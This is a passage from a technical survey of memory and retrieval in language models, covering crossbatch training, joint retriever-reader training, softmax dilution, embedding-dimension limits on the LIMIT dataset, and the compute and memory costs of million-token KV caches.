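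The remedy, crossbatch training, deliberately exposes the layer to distractors. At each step, the model computes keys and values for two consecutive chunks from every document in the batch. Each token then attends to the earlier part of its own chunk, the previous chunk of its own document, and the previous chunks of d − 1 other documents. The loss is still the usual next-token prediction loss. Since the model computes all these keys in the same step, none are stale and all of them, including the irrelevant ones, receive gradients.

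The model reads a large memory only after training, using exact lookup to find the 128 closest keys. It can also learn from short documents, whereas Memorizing Transformers needs long ones to fill its memory.

Training has to start with few distractors, because with many the model tended to ignore the previous chunk altogether. Tworkowski and colleagues therefore started with d of 8 or less and later raised it to 64 or more. More distractors gave better results, but 128 was the most that fitted in one processor's memory.

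A small model trained on texts of 512 tokens looked up dictionary entries with more than 92% accuracy using a memory of 16 million tokens. Tworkowski and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model with 3 billion parameters, using contexts of 8,000 tokens. It found a hidden passkey 94.5% of the time in prompts of 100,000 tokens and 73% at 256,000. This model used full attention over the memory because nearest-neighbour lookup performed about the same and was harder to implement.

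Tworkowski and colleagues tested how much the gradient helps by training models on books with only the previous chunk as memory and no distractors. With 512-token chunks, perplexity was 14.18 when gradients reached the stored keys and 14.68 with the method of Memorizing Transformers. With 2,048-token chunks, it was 14.11 and 14.43, respectively. These gains of 2–3% fit with Wu and colleagues' finding that the gradient matters little within one document. When the memory also held other books, models trained with gradients and distractors did better, and their advantage grew with the size of the memory.

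The two methods can also be combined. A model trained for 499,000 steps with crossbatch and then 1,000 with a cached memory reached a lower perplexity than one trained with the cached memory for all 500,000 steps. Crossbatch probably trains the model to produce well-separated keys, which makes it easier to learn to use a large memory afterwards.

### Training retrieval and reading together

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to train the retriever and the reader on the same loss. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does this with a straight-through estimator. It returns the top k documents, as in an ordinary lookup, but computes the gradient as if it had used a softmax over all the candidates.

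In the four-slot memory from the first section, top-1 lookup returns 10. If the right answer is 20, a straight-through gradient raises the score of slot 2, although the lookup never returned it. The gradient reaches unselected slots, but it is biased because it is computed for a read that didn't happen. He and colleagues keep the document vectors frozen, which avoids staleness but leaves them with the limits of a fixed store.

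Gong and colleagues choose the slots at random during training, favouring those with high scores. For a chosen set I with loss L, their gradient is

λ (L − b) ∇log π(I) + ∇L

π(I) is the probability of choosing that set, and b is the average loss on the other examples in the batch. If the set's loss is lower than b, the first term makes the set more likely to be chosen next time. The second term adjusts the weights within the set, as a top-k softmax does. The first term is noisy, so a factor λ between 0 and 1 scales it down. On a synthetic problem, this method beat earlier ones by more than 20% at selecting the best item. For document search, Gong and colleagues apply it to a reranker, which rescores a shortlist of documents. A document missing from the shortlist therefore still gets no training signal.

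Other designs build the lookup into the language model. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains document selection and answering as one model. *MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) retrieves stored states once per input and turns them into a KV cache for every attention layer.

Joint training can improve one component at the expense of the other. *ResRank* (2026) trains an encoder together with a reranker. Without an extra loss for retrieval, the encoder became much worse at finding documents on its own. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) found that an earlier joint method improved retrieval on two datasets but made the generated answers worse, while its own method improved both.

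*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) reports that training a reranker and a generator together beat training either one alone on all four of its datasets, but this doesn't show that joint training is better than training both separately. The jointly trained generator also depended less on the exact ranking, so improving the reranker further had less effect.

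Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the more useful comparison. They paired each of two dense retrievers with each of two language models and tested the four systems on two sets of questions, using a store of 29.9 million Wikipedia passages. In separate training, the retriever learned from labelled passages, and the language model learned from passages that the original retriever found. Joint training used the method of Lewis and colleagues, without passage labels. This table shows averages over the four systems.

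| Training | HotPotQA: correct answers | HotPotQA: recall@5 | HotPotQA: hours | PopQA: correct answers | PopQA: recall@5 | PopQA: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 19.1% | 0 | 12.6% | 17.4% | 0 |
| Retriever only | 11.1% | 21.4% | 3.5 | 18.2% | 30.8% | 0.4 |
| Language model only | 28.4% | 19.1% | 23.8 | 32.1% | 17.4% | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3% | 21.4% | 27.4 | 40.6% | 30.8% | 3.2 |
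| Both, jointly | 29.5% | 24.3% | 49.3 | 41.6% | 33.1% | 8.0 |

Joint training raised recall of the relevant passages by 2–3 points, but it improved the answers by only 0.2 and 1.0 points and took about twice as long. Lawton and colleagues recommend separate training whenever passage labels are available and joint training mainly when they aren't.

They also trained the language model first and then the retriever, again without labels, and got almost the same accuracy as with joint training. They rank this as the slowest option, but their figures conflict. The summary gives an average of 61 hours on HotPotQA, while the times for the four individual systems average about 37, which would make it faster than joint training.

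The comparison may have put both methods at a disadvantage. The separately trained retriever used batches of only 8 questions, so it had few wrong passages to learn from, and larger batches might have closed the gap in recall. The joint runs reused learning rates tuned for the two-stage version, because searching for the best pair would have taken too much computation. Either choice could easily have changed the results by more than the difference between the methods.

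## How many stored items each read can tell apart

Training can widen the margin between the right slot's score and its rivals' scores, but a margin that is enough in a small memory may not be enough in a large one. A softmax gives every rival some weight, so their combined weight grows as slots are added. The margin needed also depends on how sharply the softmax favours higher scores. Nearest-neighbour lookup avoids these two limits, but both methods are limited by the vectors' dimension (how many numbers each one contains). Vectors with few dimensions can point in only so many clearly different directions, so in a large enough memory some wrong key will outscore the right one.

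### The margin a softmax needs

Suppose the right slot has a score of s and the other n − 1 slots all score s − Δ, so that the margin is Δ. At a temperature of 1, the weight on the right slot is

w = exp(s) / (exp(s) + (n − 1) exp(s − Δ)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−Δ))

With a margin of 10, the right slot gets a weight of 0.96 among 1,000 slots, 0.69 among 10,000 and 0.02 among a million. Solving for the margin gives

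Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

At a temperature of 1, the right slot needs a margin Δ of 6.9 to hold half the weight among 1,000 slots, and 13.8 among a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of slots adds about 2.3 to the required margin. At temperature T, the weight depends on Δ / T, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the margin.

If the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on any one slot must shrink toward zero as the number of slots n grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They assumed that every score lies between a minimum and a maximum that are δ apart. A slot's weight is largest when it has the maximum score and all the others have the minimum, so no weight can exceed exp(δ / T) / n. By the same argument, no weight can fall below exp(−δ / T) / n. Every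 weight therefore shrinks at the rate 1/n, which they call dispersion.

The scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary have been proved to stay within fixed bounds, however long the text. An attention read is a weighted average, so it can't leave the range of the values it averages. The outputs of each layer, and the queries and keys computed from them, therefore stay within a fixed region.

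The proof doesn't show how soon this matters, which depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the average spread per head was 5.7. At a temperature of 1, such a head can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest spread was 14.8, which would let a head put half its weight on one token among 2.6 million. So some heads already can't single out a token among 4,000, while others could do so among far more. This dilution probably explains much of the collapse that Gollapudi and colleagues saw near a million tokens.

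### Making the scores grow with the logarithm of the memory

Since the required margin grows like log n, one remedy is to multiply the scores by something that also grows like log n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaced the softmax with

wᵢ = exp((s log n) zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp((s log n) zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of slot i and s is now a number that each head learns. For n − 1 equal rivals, the weight on the right slot becomes 1 / (1 + (n − 1) n^(−sΔ)). If sΔ is greater than 1, this approaches 1 as the memory grows, and if sΔ is less than 1, it approaches 0. The dividing line is a margin of 1/s at any memory size.

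The table uses s = 0.145, which makes the two formulas agree at 1,000 slots and puts the dividing line at 6.9.

| Slots | Softmax, margin 10 | Scalable-Softmax, margin 10 | Scalable-Softmax, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.129 |
| 10,000 | 0.688 | 0.984 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 0.180 | 0.994 | 0.040 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.998 | 0.022 |

Nakanishi got the logarithm from an experiment. He trained a 162-million-parameter model whose softmax had a separate learned multiplier for every context length up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

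Nakanishi then trained models with the new formula on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Their training loss was about 0.008 lower than with an ordinary softmax, and they could still find a key piece of information reasonably accurately in contexts up to 10 times as long as those in training. Part of the advantage may come from a setting he changed in how the models encode position to test long contexts, because this change alone made the ordinary model worse even on short texts.

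Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, checked the logarithmic rule on the card game SET, using an attention layer with hand-chosen weights so that only the temperature could cause errors. Three cards form a set if each attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The layer scores every pair of cards on the table to find one that completes a set with the card in hand. A temperature tuned for 8 cards began to fail at 48 cards, and one tuned for 32 began to fail at 256. When the temperature was lowered as the logarithm of the number of pairs grew, the layer read every deal correctly up to 364 cards, the largest size tested.

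### How attention can store exponentially many patterns

Hopfield networks, introduced in 1982, store patterns in a single matrix of connections and recover a complete pattern from a damaged copy. With small errors allowed, the classical kind holds about 0.138d random patterns of dimension d, or about 18 patterns when d is 128. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) proved that a modern version can hold a number that grows exponentially with d, a well-known result that seems to contradict dispersion.

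The network keeps each pattern separately. To recover one, it replaces a query with a softmax-weighted average of all the patterns. This is an attention read in which each pattern is both key and value. A pattern counts as stored if every query that starts in some region around it converges to the same point in that region, and if no two patterns' regions overlap.

The theorem assumes random patterns, each of length K√(d − 1). With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least

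N = √p × c^((d − 1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on K, the temperature, p and, slightly, d. With K = 3, a temperature of 1 and p = 0.001, c is about 3.15 at d = 20, which guarantees only 7 patterns. At d = 128, c is about 3.10 and the formula gives about 10¹⁴.

The crucial quantity is a pattern's separation, defined as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. This is the margin when the query equals the pattern. For a query very close to the pattern, the retrieval error is at most

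2e (N − 1) M exp(−Δ / T)

where e is about 2.718, M is the length of the longest pattern and Δ is the separation. To keep this error fixed as N grows, Δ / T has to grow like log N, just as in the calculation for equal rivals.

The two results agree because the patterns in the theorem have a very large margin. At d = 128, each pattern's dot product with itself is 1,143, while the dot product of two random patterns is typically around 100 in size. The first grows in proportion to d and the second only in proportion to √d, so the margin grows roughly in proportion to d. The number of other patterns that a stored pattern can outweigh grows exponentially with its margin, and therefore with d. If d, K and the temperature stay fixed while the number of patterns keeps growing, the weights disperse because the scores are bounded. The theorem gives a number of patterns that can be stored before that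 happens.

Trained transformers are far from meeting these conditions. The spread of scores in Gemma 2B averaged 5.7, while the theorem's margins are in the hundreds. The query also has to start close to its pattern. In the general form of the error bound, each unit of distance between them can reduce the separation by up to 2M, or about 68 at d = 128. If several patterns lie close together, the read returns roughly their average.

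### Storing every pair in one matrix

Attention can hold so many patterns partly because it keeps every key and value. Linear attention removes the softmax and adds all the pairs into one matrix, like the classical Hopfield network:

S = Σᵢ kᵢ vᵢᵀ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of slot i. Multiplying this matrix by the query gives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its score.

In the four-slot memory from the first section, the keys are (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1), and the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The matrix contains only two numbers, 130 and −10, and the original pairs cannot be recovered from them. The query (1, 2) returns 130 − 20 = 110, which equals 4 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 40. Dividing by the total score of 7 gives 15.7, which is further from the best match's value of 10 than the softmax read of 12.41 is.

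For keys of length 1, a query equal to key j returns vⱼ plus every other value multiplied by the dot product of its key with kⱼ. This interference disappears only if all the keys are at right angles to one another, which is possible for at most d keys. With more keys, the network has to pick out the right value despite the interference. For random keys and values, a rough calculation gives the right value the highest score among V possible values as long as there are fewer than about S / (2 ln V) pairs, where S is the number of entries in the matrix. For 4,096 possible values, the limit is about S / 17.

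Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found the same kind of limit in trained networks, at about half that number. Their models read a list of random key-value pairs and then had to give the value for each key. With 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, linear attention recalled about S / 32 pairs, or 32 pairs with a matrix of 1,024 entries. With 32,768 tokens, it recalled about S / 36. Accuracy declined gradually as they added pairs, and changing the number of parameters or heads made little difference for a fixed S. Softmax attention solved all the settings in their main comparison.

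One layer, with a matrix as large as those in their language models, still learned to recall 3,018 of 4,096 pairs, or 3,442 with DeltaNet's update rule. But ordinary language-model training didn't bring out this capacity. The linear models did worst on rare pairs of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, where their loss was 0.12–0.22 higher than softmax attention's. On other tokens the two were about equal. Dennis and colleagues' table also has a fixed size, but it keeps stored pairs in separate cells, so they interfere only when their codes match.

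### When a wrong key scores highest

A top-1 lookup avoids dilution because it reads only one slot, but it fails if any other slot outscores the right one, which becomes more likely as the number of keys grows.

Random keys show how quickly the risk grows. Take n keys of length 1 pointing in random directions, none of them related to the query. The cosine between the query and a random key follows roughly a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The chance that it exceeds c is about exp(−c²d / 2), so around n exp(−c²d / 2) keys will exceed c. That number falls to one at

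c = √(2 ln n / d)

so this is roughly the cosine of the strongest rival. With a million keys of dimension 128 it is 0.46, which means that the right key must have a cosine above 0.46 to come first. With a thousand keys the threshold is 0.33, and with a billion it is 0.57. Keys of dimension 768 bring the threshold for a million down to 0.19.

Solving the formula for the number of keys shows that a lookup can handle about exp(c²d / 2) random keys at a given cosine c, which is exponential in the dimension d. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the number also grows exponentially for the best possible arrangement of keys. A dimension that grows in proportion to log L is both necessary and sufficient to keep L vectors apart by a fixed angle.

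Softmax attention has the same threshold, and it also needs the right temperature T. With n random keys of dimension d, a right key whose cosine with the query is c gets a weight of about 1 / (1 + n exp(1 / (2dT²) − c / T)). If there are a million keys of dimension 128 and the right one has a cosine of 0.8, it gets 0.2% of the weight at T = 0.1, 65% at T = 0.05 and 99.9% at T = 0.033. If its cosine is below 0.46, no temperature gives it most of the weight. At the best temperature, attention can tell apart about as many random keys as a nearest-neighbour lookup can.

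Real encoders don't spread their vectors this evenly. Kulkarni and colleagues found that gte-base gives similar vectors even to random questions, which leaves a much smaller gap between the right question's similarity score and the others.

### The dimension needed to return any set of documents

A read often has to return several slots at once, and some sets of slots may be impossible to return. For example, suppose the keys are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The middle key is the average of the other two, so its score is always halfway between theirs, and no query can rank both of them above it.

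Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many dimensions a store needs to avoid such cases. They consider n documents and require that for every set of k documents there is a query that ranks exactly those k first, with each of them scoring at least Δ more than any other document. All the vectors have length 1. The dimension must then satisfy

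d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 2/Δ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof takes two different sets, A and B, with queries q_A and q_B. Pick a document x that is in A but not in B, and a document y that is in B but not in A. The first query scores x at least Δ above y, so q_A · (x − y) ≥ Δ. The second does the reverse, so q_B · (y − x) ≥ Δ. Adding these gives

(q_A − q_B) · (x − y) ≥ 2Δ

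Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so q_A and q_B must be at least Δ apart for every pair of sets A and B. Balls of radius Δ/2 around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + Δ/2. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so there are at most ((1 + Δ/2) / (Δ/2))^d = (1 + 2/Δ)^d balls. There is one ball for each set, so C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 2/Δ)^d, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

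Weller and colleagues computed the smallest dimension that the bound allows for a margin of 0.2, which they consider typical of current models.

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 |
| 100 billion | 21 | 100 | 905 |

Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. For small k, the bound is far below both figures.

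One experiment tested how many dimensions are needed in practice by skipping the encoder and letting gradient descent adjust the document and query vectors directly. At each dimension d, documents were added until the method could no longer rank every pair of documents as the top two for its query (k = 2). It handled 47 documents at d = 12 and 626 at d = 45, although the bound allows 626 documents with only 6 dimensions. A cubic curve fitted to these results extrapolates to 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. I wouldn't put much weight on these extrapolations, because the curve was fitted only to dimensions of 45 and below.

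### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a test in plain language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a made-up person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

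The table shows recall as a percentage. BM25 matches words and uses no learned vectors. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token. It matches each query token to the most similar token in a document and adds up the similarity scores. The other three are dense retrievers, also called single-vector encoders.

| Retriever | Dimension | LIMIT, recall@2 | LIMIT, recall@100 | 46 documents, recall@2 |
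|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | – | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

The single-vector encoders did very badly on a task a person would find trivial. Training on similar questions about other likes hardly helped, raising one encoder's recall@10 from near zero to at most 2.8%. BM25 did well because the questions repeat words from the documents. Replacing those words with synonyms in the small version cut its score by 89%, to below that of most of the single-vector encoders.

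Weller and colleagues also gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it answered every question correctly.

### How far the dimension explains the scores

Weller and colleagues attributed the low scores mainly to limited dimension, but several groups have since disputed this. Results on the small version of LIMIT were already a problem for their explanation, because gradient descent fitted it in 12 dimensions while encoders with over 4,000 dimensions couldn't solve it.

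S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed out that an older mathematical result shows 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return any k documents, however many documents there are. For LIMIT, where k is 2, that is five dimensions. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also found that the dimension needed is proportional to k and doesn't depend on the collection's size.

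These results require only the correct order, so the margin can be tiny. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses the construction that uses 2k + 1 dimensions. For k = 2, five dimensions are enough in theory, but with 50,000 documents the guaranteed margin is about 10⁻²⁰, far too small for the four-byte numbers that computers usually store.

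Once a margin is required, the dimension needed depends on the size of the collection again, but only logarithmically. Bangachev and colleagues proved that a dimension proportional to k log(n / k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible. They use this to explain why vectors of about 1,000 dimensions work for billions of documents. The result also shows that the earlier bound is too low by a factor of about log k when the margin is near its maximum.

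The best possible margin shrinks as k grows. Wang and colleagues calculated that it can't exceed about 1/√k in a large collection, whatever the dimension. That is 0.32 for k = 10 and 0.1 for k = 100. For k = 100, Weller and colleagues' table lists the minimum dimensions for a margin of 0.2, which no dimension can achieve. With a margin of 0.1, the minimum for a million documents falls from 425 to 335 dimensions.

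The limits that Weller and colleagues found with gradient descent also depend partly on the training loss. They used InfoNCE, which applies a softmax over all the documents. Bangachev and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid loss, which is computed separately for each query-document pair, and found that the sigmoid loss could separate the documents in far fewer dimensions.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They froze document vectors from existing encoders and, for each question, searched for a query vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, including LIMIT, the vectors they found gave a recall of over 95%, even for DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions. The encoders' own query vectors rarely gave a recall above 50%, and often gave less than 25%.

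Fine-tuning a Qwen3 encoder fitted it to the training questions but didn't carry over to new ones. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that need reasoning, its recall was 98% on the training questions and 25% on the others. On LIMIT, it learned the training questions perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones, even though every relevant document had appeared in training. GTE-ModernColBERT scored 99.8% on new questions after the same kind of training.

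I think Wikum and colleagues' results settle most of the dispute about LIMIT, since the document vectors could have supported much better scores. But their ceiling is generous, because the search is given the right answers, handles each question separately and requires only the correct order. Some of the vectors it finds may therefore separate right from wrong answers by margins too small to survive compression. Wikum and colleagues also note that the gap between actual and possible scores depends partly on how they fine-tuned the encoders.

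They also proved that learning to produce the right query vector can be hard. In their artificial task, each bit of the right document's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small network can compute this code perfectly. But a learner that uses only averages over the training data, which is roughly how gradient descent works with large batches, needs exponentially many such averages to do better than chance. An algorithm that solves equations from individual examples can find the rule quickly.

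Dimension can still be the obstacle in other tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while moderately sized multi-vector representations are enough. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning barely helped single-vector encoders but greatly improved multi-vector ones.

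### The same geometry inside an attention head

The same geometry applies to an attention head, because it also scores slots by dot product and softmax preserves the order of the scores. With keys at (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), no head can give both outer slots more weight than the middle one, at any temperature. Vaswani and colleagues' heads had 64-dimensional keys. By Weller and colleagues' bound, such a head couldn't single out every possible set of 10 tokens among 100 million with a margin of 0.2, because that takes at least 71 dimensions. The margin here is relative to the lengths of the query and the longest key, since keys can have any length.

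A transformer can get around this in ways that a single-vector retriever can't. Two heads can each read one of the outer slots, and a later layer can combine the results. Each document in the context also has many keys, one for every token in every head, much as in a multi-vector model. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the small version of LIMIT.

### Reading the same weights softly and then as a hard maximum

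Mohsenvand's main experiment separates dilution from the other reasons a read picks the wrong slot. The task, which Veličković and colleagues had used earlier, is to find the highest-priority item in a set and name which of ten classes it belongs to. Mohsenvand trained the networks on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested them on much larger sets, using the same weights with two kinds of read. The soft read used the softmax as trained, and the hard read took only the highest-scoring item, which is equivalent to a softmax temperature of zero.

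| Network | Soft read, 4,096 items | Hard read, 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention with learned scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Direct comparison of priorities, trained with a soft count | 42% | at least 99.96% |

The second network compares priorities inside the layer. For each item, it counts the other items with a higher priority, and the answer is the item with none. It had learned the right comparisons, and the error came only from the soft count, so the hard read fixed it.

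The first network's hard read still failed on almost two-thirds of the sets, because the learned scores were slightly wrong. The score rose with priority, but each class had its own small offset, between 0.002 and 0.006 of the priority range. If priorities are spread evenly, the top two items in a set of 16 are about 0.06 apart on average, so training never exposed the offsets. In a set of 4,096 they are about 0.0002 apart, and the offsets determine which one scores highest. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at that size to within half a percentage point. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution. A lookup in an external store probably has the same weakness, since an encoder's small errors matter more as the store fills with similar items.

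Veličković and colleagues had also warned against setting the temperature to zero in a trained transformer. A head needs large parameters to produce sharp weights, and large parameters encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to score highest. They suggested adjusting the temperature to the input instead.

Even with hard reads, a network that runs the same layer repeatedly can accumulate small errors in the numbers it passes from one loop to the next. Mohsenvand trained one such network to perform depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path to its end before turning back. At each step the network had to name the node it came from. At the depths covered in training, the right node scored about 15 higher than the best-scoring wrong node. Deeper in the graph this margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network named the wrong node wherever the margin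 was negative.

Mohsenvand's alternative fixes this by no longer carrying these numbers forward. In every loop, it rebuilds its state from the original input and from yes-or-no results of comparisons, which can't drift. It ran depth-first search correctly on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

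## What a read costs and when full attention is affordable

An accurate read is useful only if the hardware can hold the memory and finish the read in time. Rae and colleagues timed networks with a single memory matrix. A transformer keeps keys and values in every layer, so each stored token takes up far more space.

### Bytes per token

The size of the KV cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

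where the 2 counts the key and the value. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. That comes to 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for a token that takes up about four bytes as text. A million tokens need 131 GB and 100 million need 13 TB. The cache would be four times as large if each of the model's 32 query heads had its own keys and values, but groups of four query heads share one set.

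A dense retriever stores far less than a KV cache because it keeps only one vector per passage. A vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes 4,096 bytes, or about 41 bytes per token for 100-token passages. The KV cache is 3,200 times as large. A kNN datastore falls in between, at about 2,052 bytes per token, because it stores a key of 1,024 two-byte numbers and a four-byte token ID for every token.

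The extra bytes in the KV cache let every head in every layer match a new token against each earlier one, whereas a passage vector only helps choose which passage to read.

### Building, holding and reading

Building a KV cache requires a pass through the whole text, called prefill, in which every token attends to all the tokens before it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed Llama-3-8B on an A100, a data-centre GPU, in *RetrievalAttention*. They had the model generate one token without a cache, which requires processing the entire prompt, so the times are close to those for prefill.

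| Prompt length (tokens) | Attention | Rest of the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 25 s | 8 s | 33 s |
| 256,000 | 96 s | 15 s | 111 s |
| 512,000 | 434 s | 31 s | 465 s |
| 1 million | 1,695 s | 70 s | 1,765 s |

Doubling the prompt length roughly quadruples the attention computation and doubles the rest. Encoding the same million tokens as separate 100-token passages avoids nearly all of the attention computation, because each token attends only within its own passage. With an encoder as large as Llama-3-8B, building the passage vectors would therefore take a little over a minute instead of half an hour.

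The GPU has to hold the cache while the model writes. On the A100 in these tests, which had 80 GB of memory, full attention worked at 200,000 tokens but ran out of memory at 500,000. A large cache also leaves less room for other requests. Qi and colleagues found that at 128,000 tokens, full attention ran out of memory with only four requests at once.

Finally, every new token reads the whole cache. In Llama-3-8B, each slot in the context adds

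32 layers × 32 query heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 262,144 multiplications

per generated token, half for scoring the key and half for averaging the value. The model also uses each of its 8 billion weights about once per token. Reading the context therefore becomes the larger share of the arithmetic beyond about 30,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it is 33 times the rest.

In practice, the GPU's memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of a read. A read over a million tokens moves 131 GB for each generated token, which takes 39 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second, the bandwidth of the chip that Berges and colleagues used. A cache that large has to be split across several chips, which can fetch their shares in parallel.

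An exact search over the 10,000 passage vectors for the same text takes 10 million multiplications and runs once per question instead of once per generated token.

### The tokens left to read, and the effect of reuse

The language model still has to read the passages that a lookup returns. Ten passages of 100 tokens make 1,000 tokens, which take Llama-3-8B about 8 trillion multiplications to process, roughly 800,000 times as much arithmetic as the search that found them. Fetching 100 passages raises the total to about 93 trillion. For a memory of this size, fetching fewer passages therefore saves far more computation than speeding up the search.

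The comparison also depends on reuse, because a system can build a cache or an index once and use it for many questions about the same text. The table below uses the counts above to estimate the arithmetic per question for a million-token text. It assumes 200-token answers, ten retrieved passages and an encoder the same size as the language model, and ignores the question's tokens.

| Questions about the text | Full attention (trillion multiplications per question) | Retrieval (trillion multiplications per question) | Ratio |
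|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139,000 | 8,000 | 17 |
| 100 | 1,440 | 90 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 11 | 6 |

When only a few questions are asked of the same memory, nearly all the work goes into building it. Over thousands of questions, the building work per question becomes small, and full attention's remaining work is reading a million slots for each token of the answer. Reusing the memory lowers the ratio of full attention's work to retrieval's to about 5.5 at best. The ratio rises again with longer answers, to about 22 at 2,000 tokens, because retrieval reads its passages once while full attention reads the whole text for every token it writes.

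These figures also assume that the operator can keep the cache between questions, which means storing 131 GB instead of 41 MB. Reading the cache from main memory or disk is slower than reading it from GPU memory, but much faster than recomputing it. *Twindex* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured speed of about 50 GB per second on the link between main memory and each GPU. At that speed the cache loads in 2.6 seconds, whereas the prefill takes half an hour on one A100.

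Edits to the text also limit how much of the cache can be reused. Above the first layer, a token's key depends on all the tokens before it, so an edit on the first page invalidates almost the whole cache. With a passage index, only the edited passage needs a new vector.

### How current models afford a million tokens

Several leading open-weight models accept a million tokens in late 2026. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gives that length in its reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and Xia and colleagues tested two other Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.2, at the same length. Google had already reported results for Gemini 1.5 Pro at up to 10 million tokens in 2024. The main change in the newer models is that long contexts take much less memory, because the models reduce the factors in the cache formula.

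DeepSeek-V4 reduces the number of stored entries. According to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, every layer reads the last 128 tokens in full and reads older text in one of two ways:

- Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, then applies a softmax to the 512 best entries. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, of which each read uses 0.2%.
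- Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and applies a softmax to all of them, about 7,800 for a million tokens.

The first is a top-k softmax, and the second is ordinary attention over a much coarser memory. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at a million tokens, the larger version of the model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the KV cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. An article also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, from Hugging Face, which hosts the model's weights, puts the cache at about 2% of the size for a standard design with 8 key-value heads and two-byte numbers.

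DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing keys and values between layers and storing them as four-bit numbers. Its cache grows by 890 bytes per token, or 890 MB for a million tokens. That is 1/147 the size of Llama-3-8B's cache, although DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters in its main network. The arithmetic per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, if a four-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

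The model also cuts prefill computation by nearly half. It computes the long-range keys and values for the upper 20 of its 40 layers directly from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper layers.

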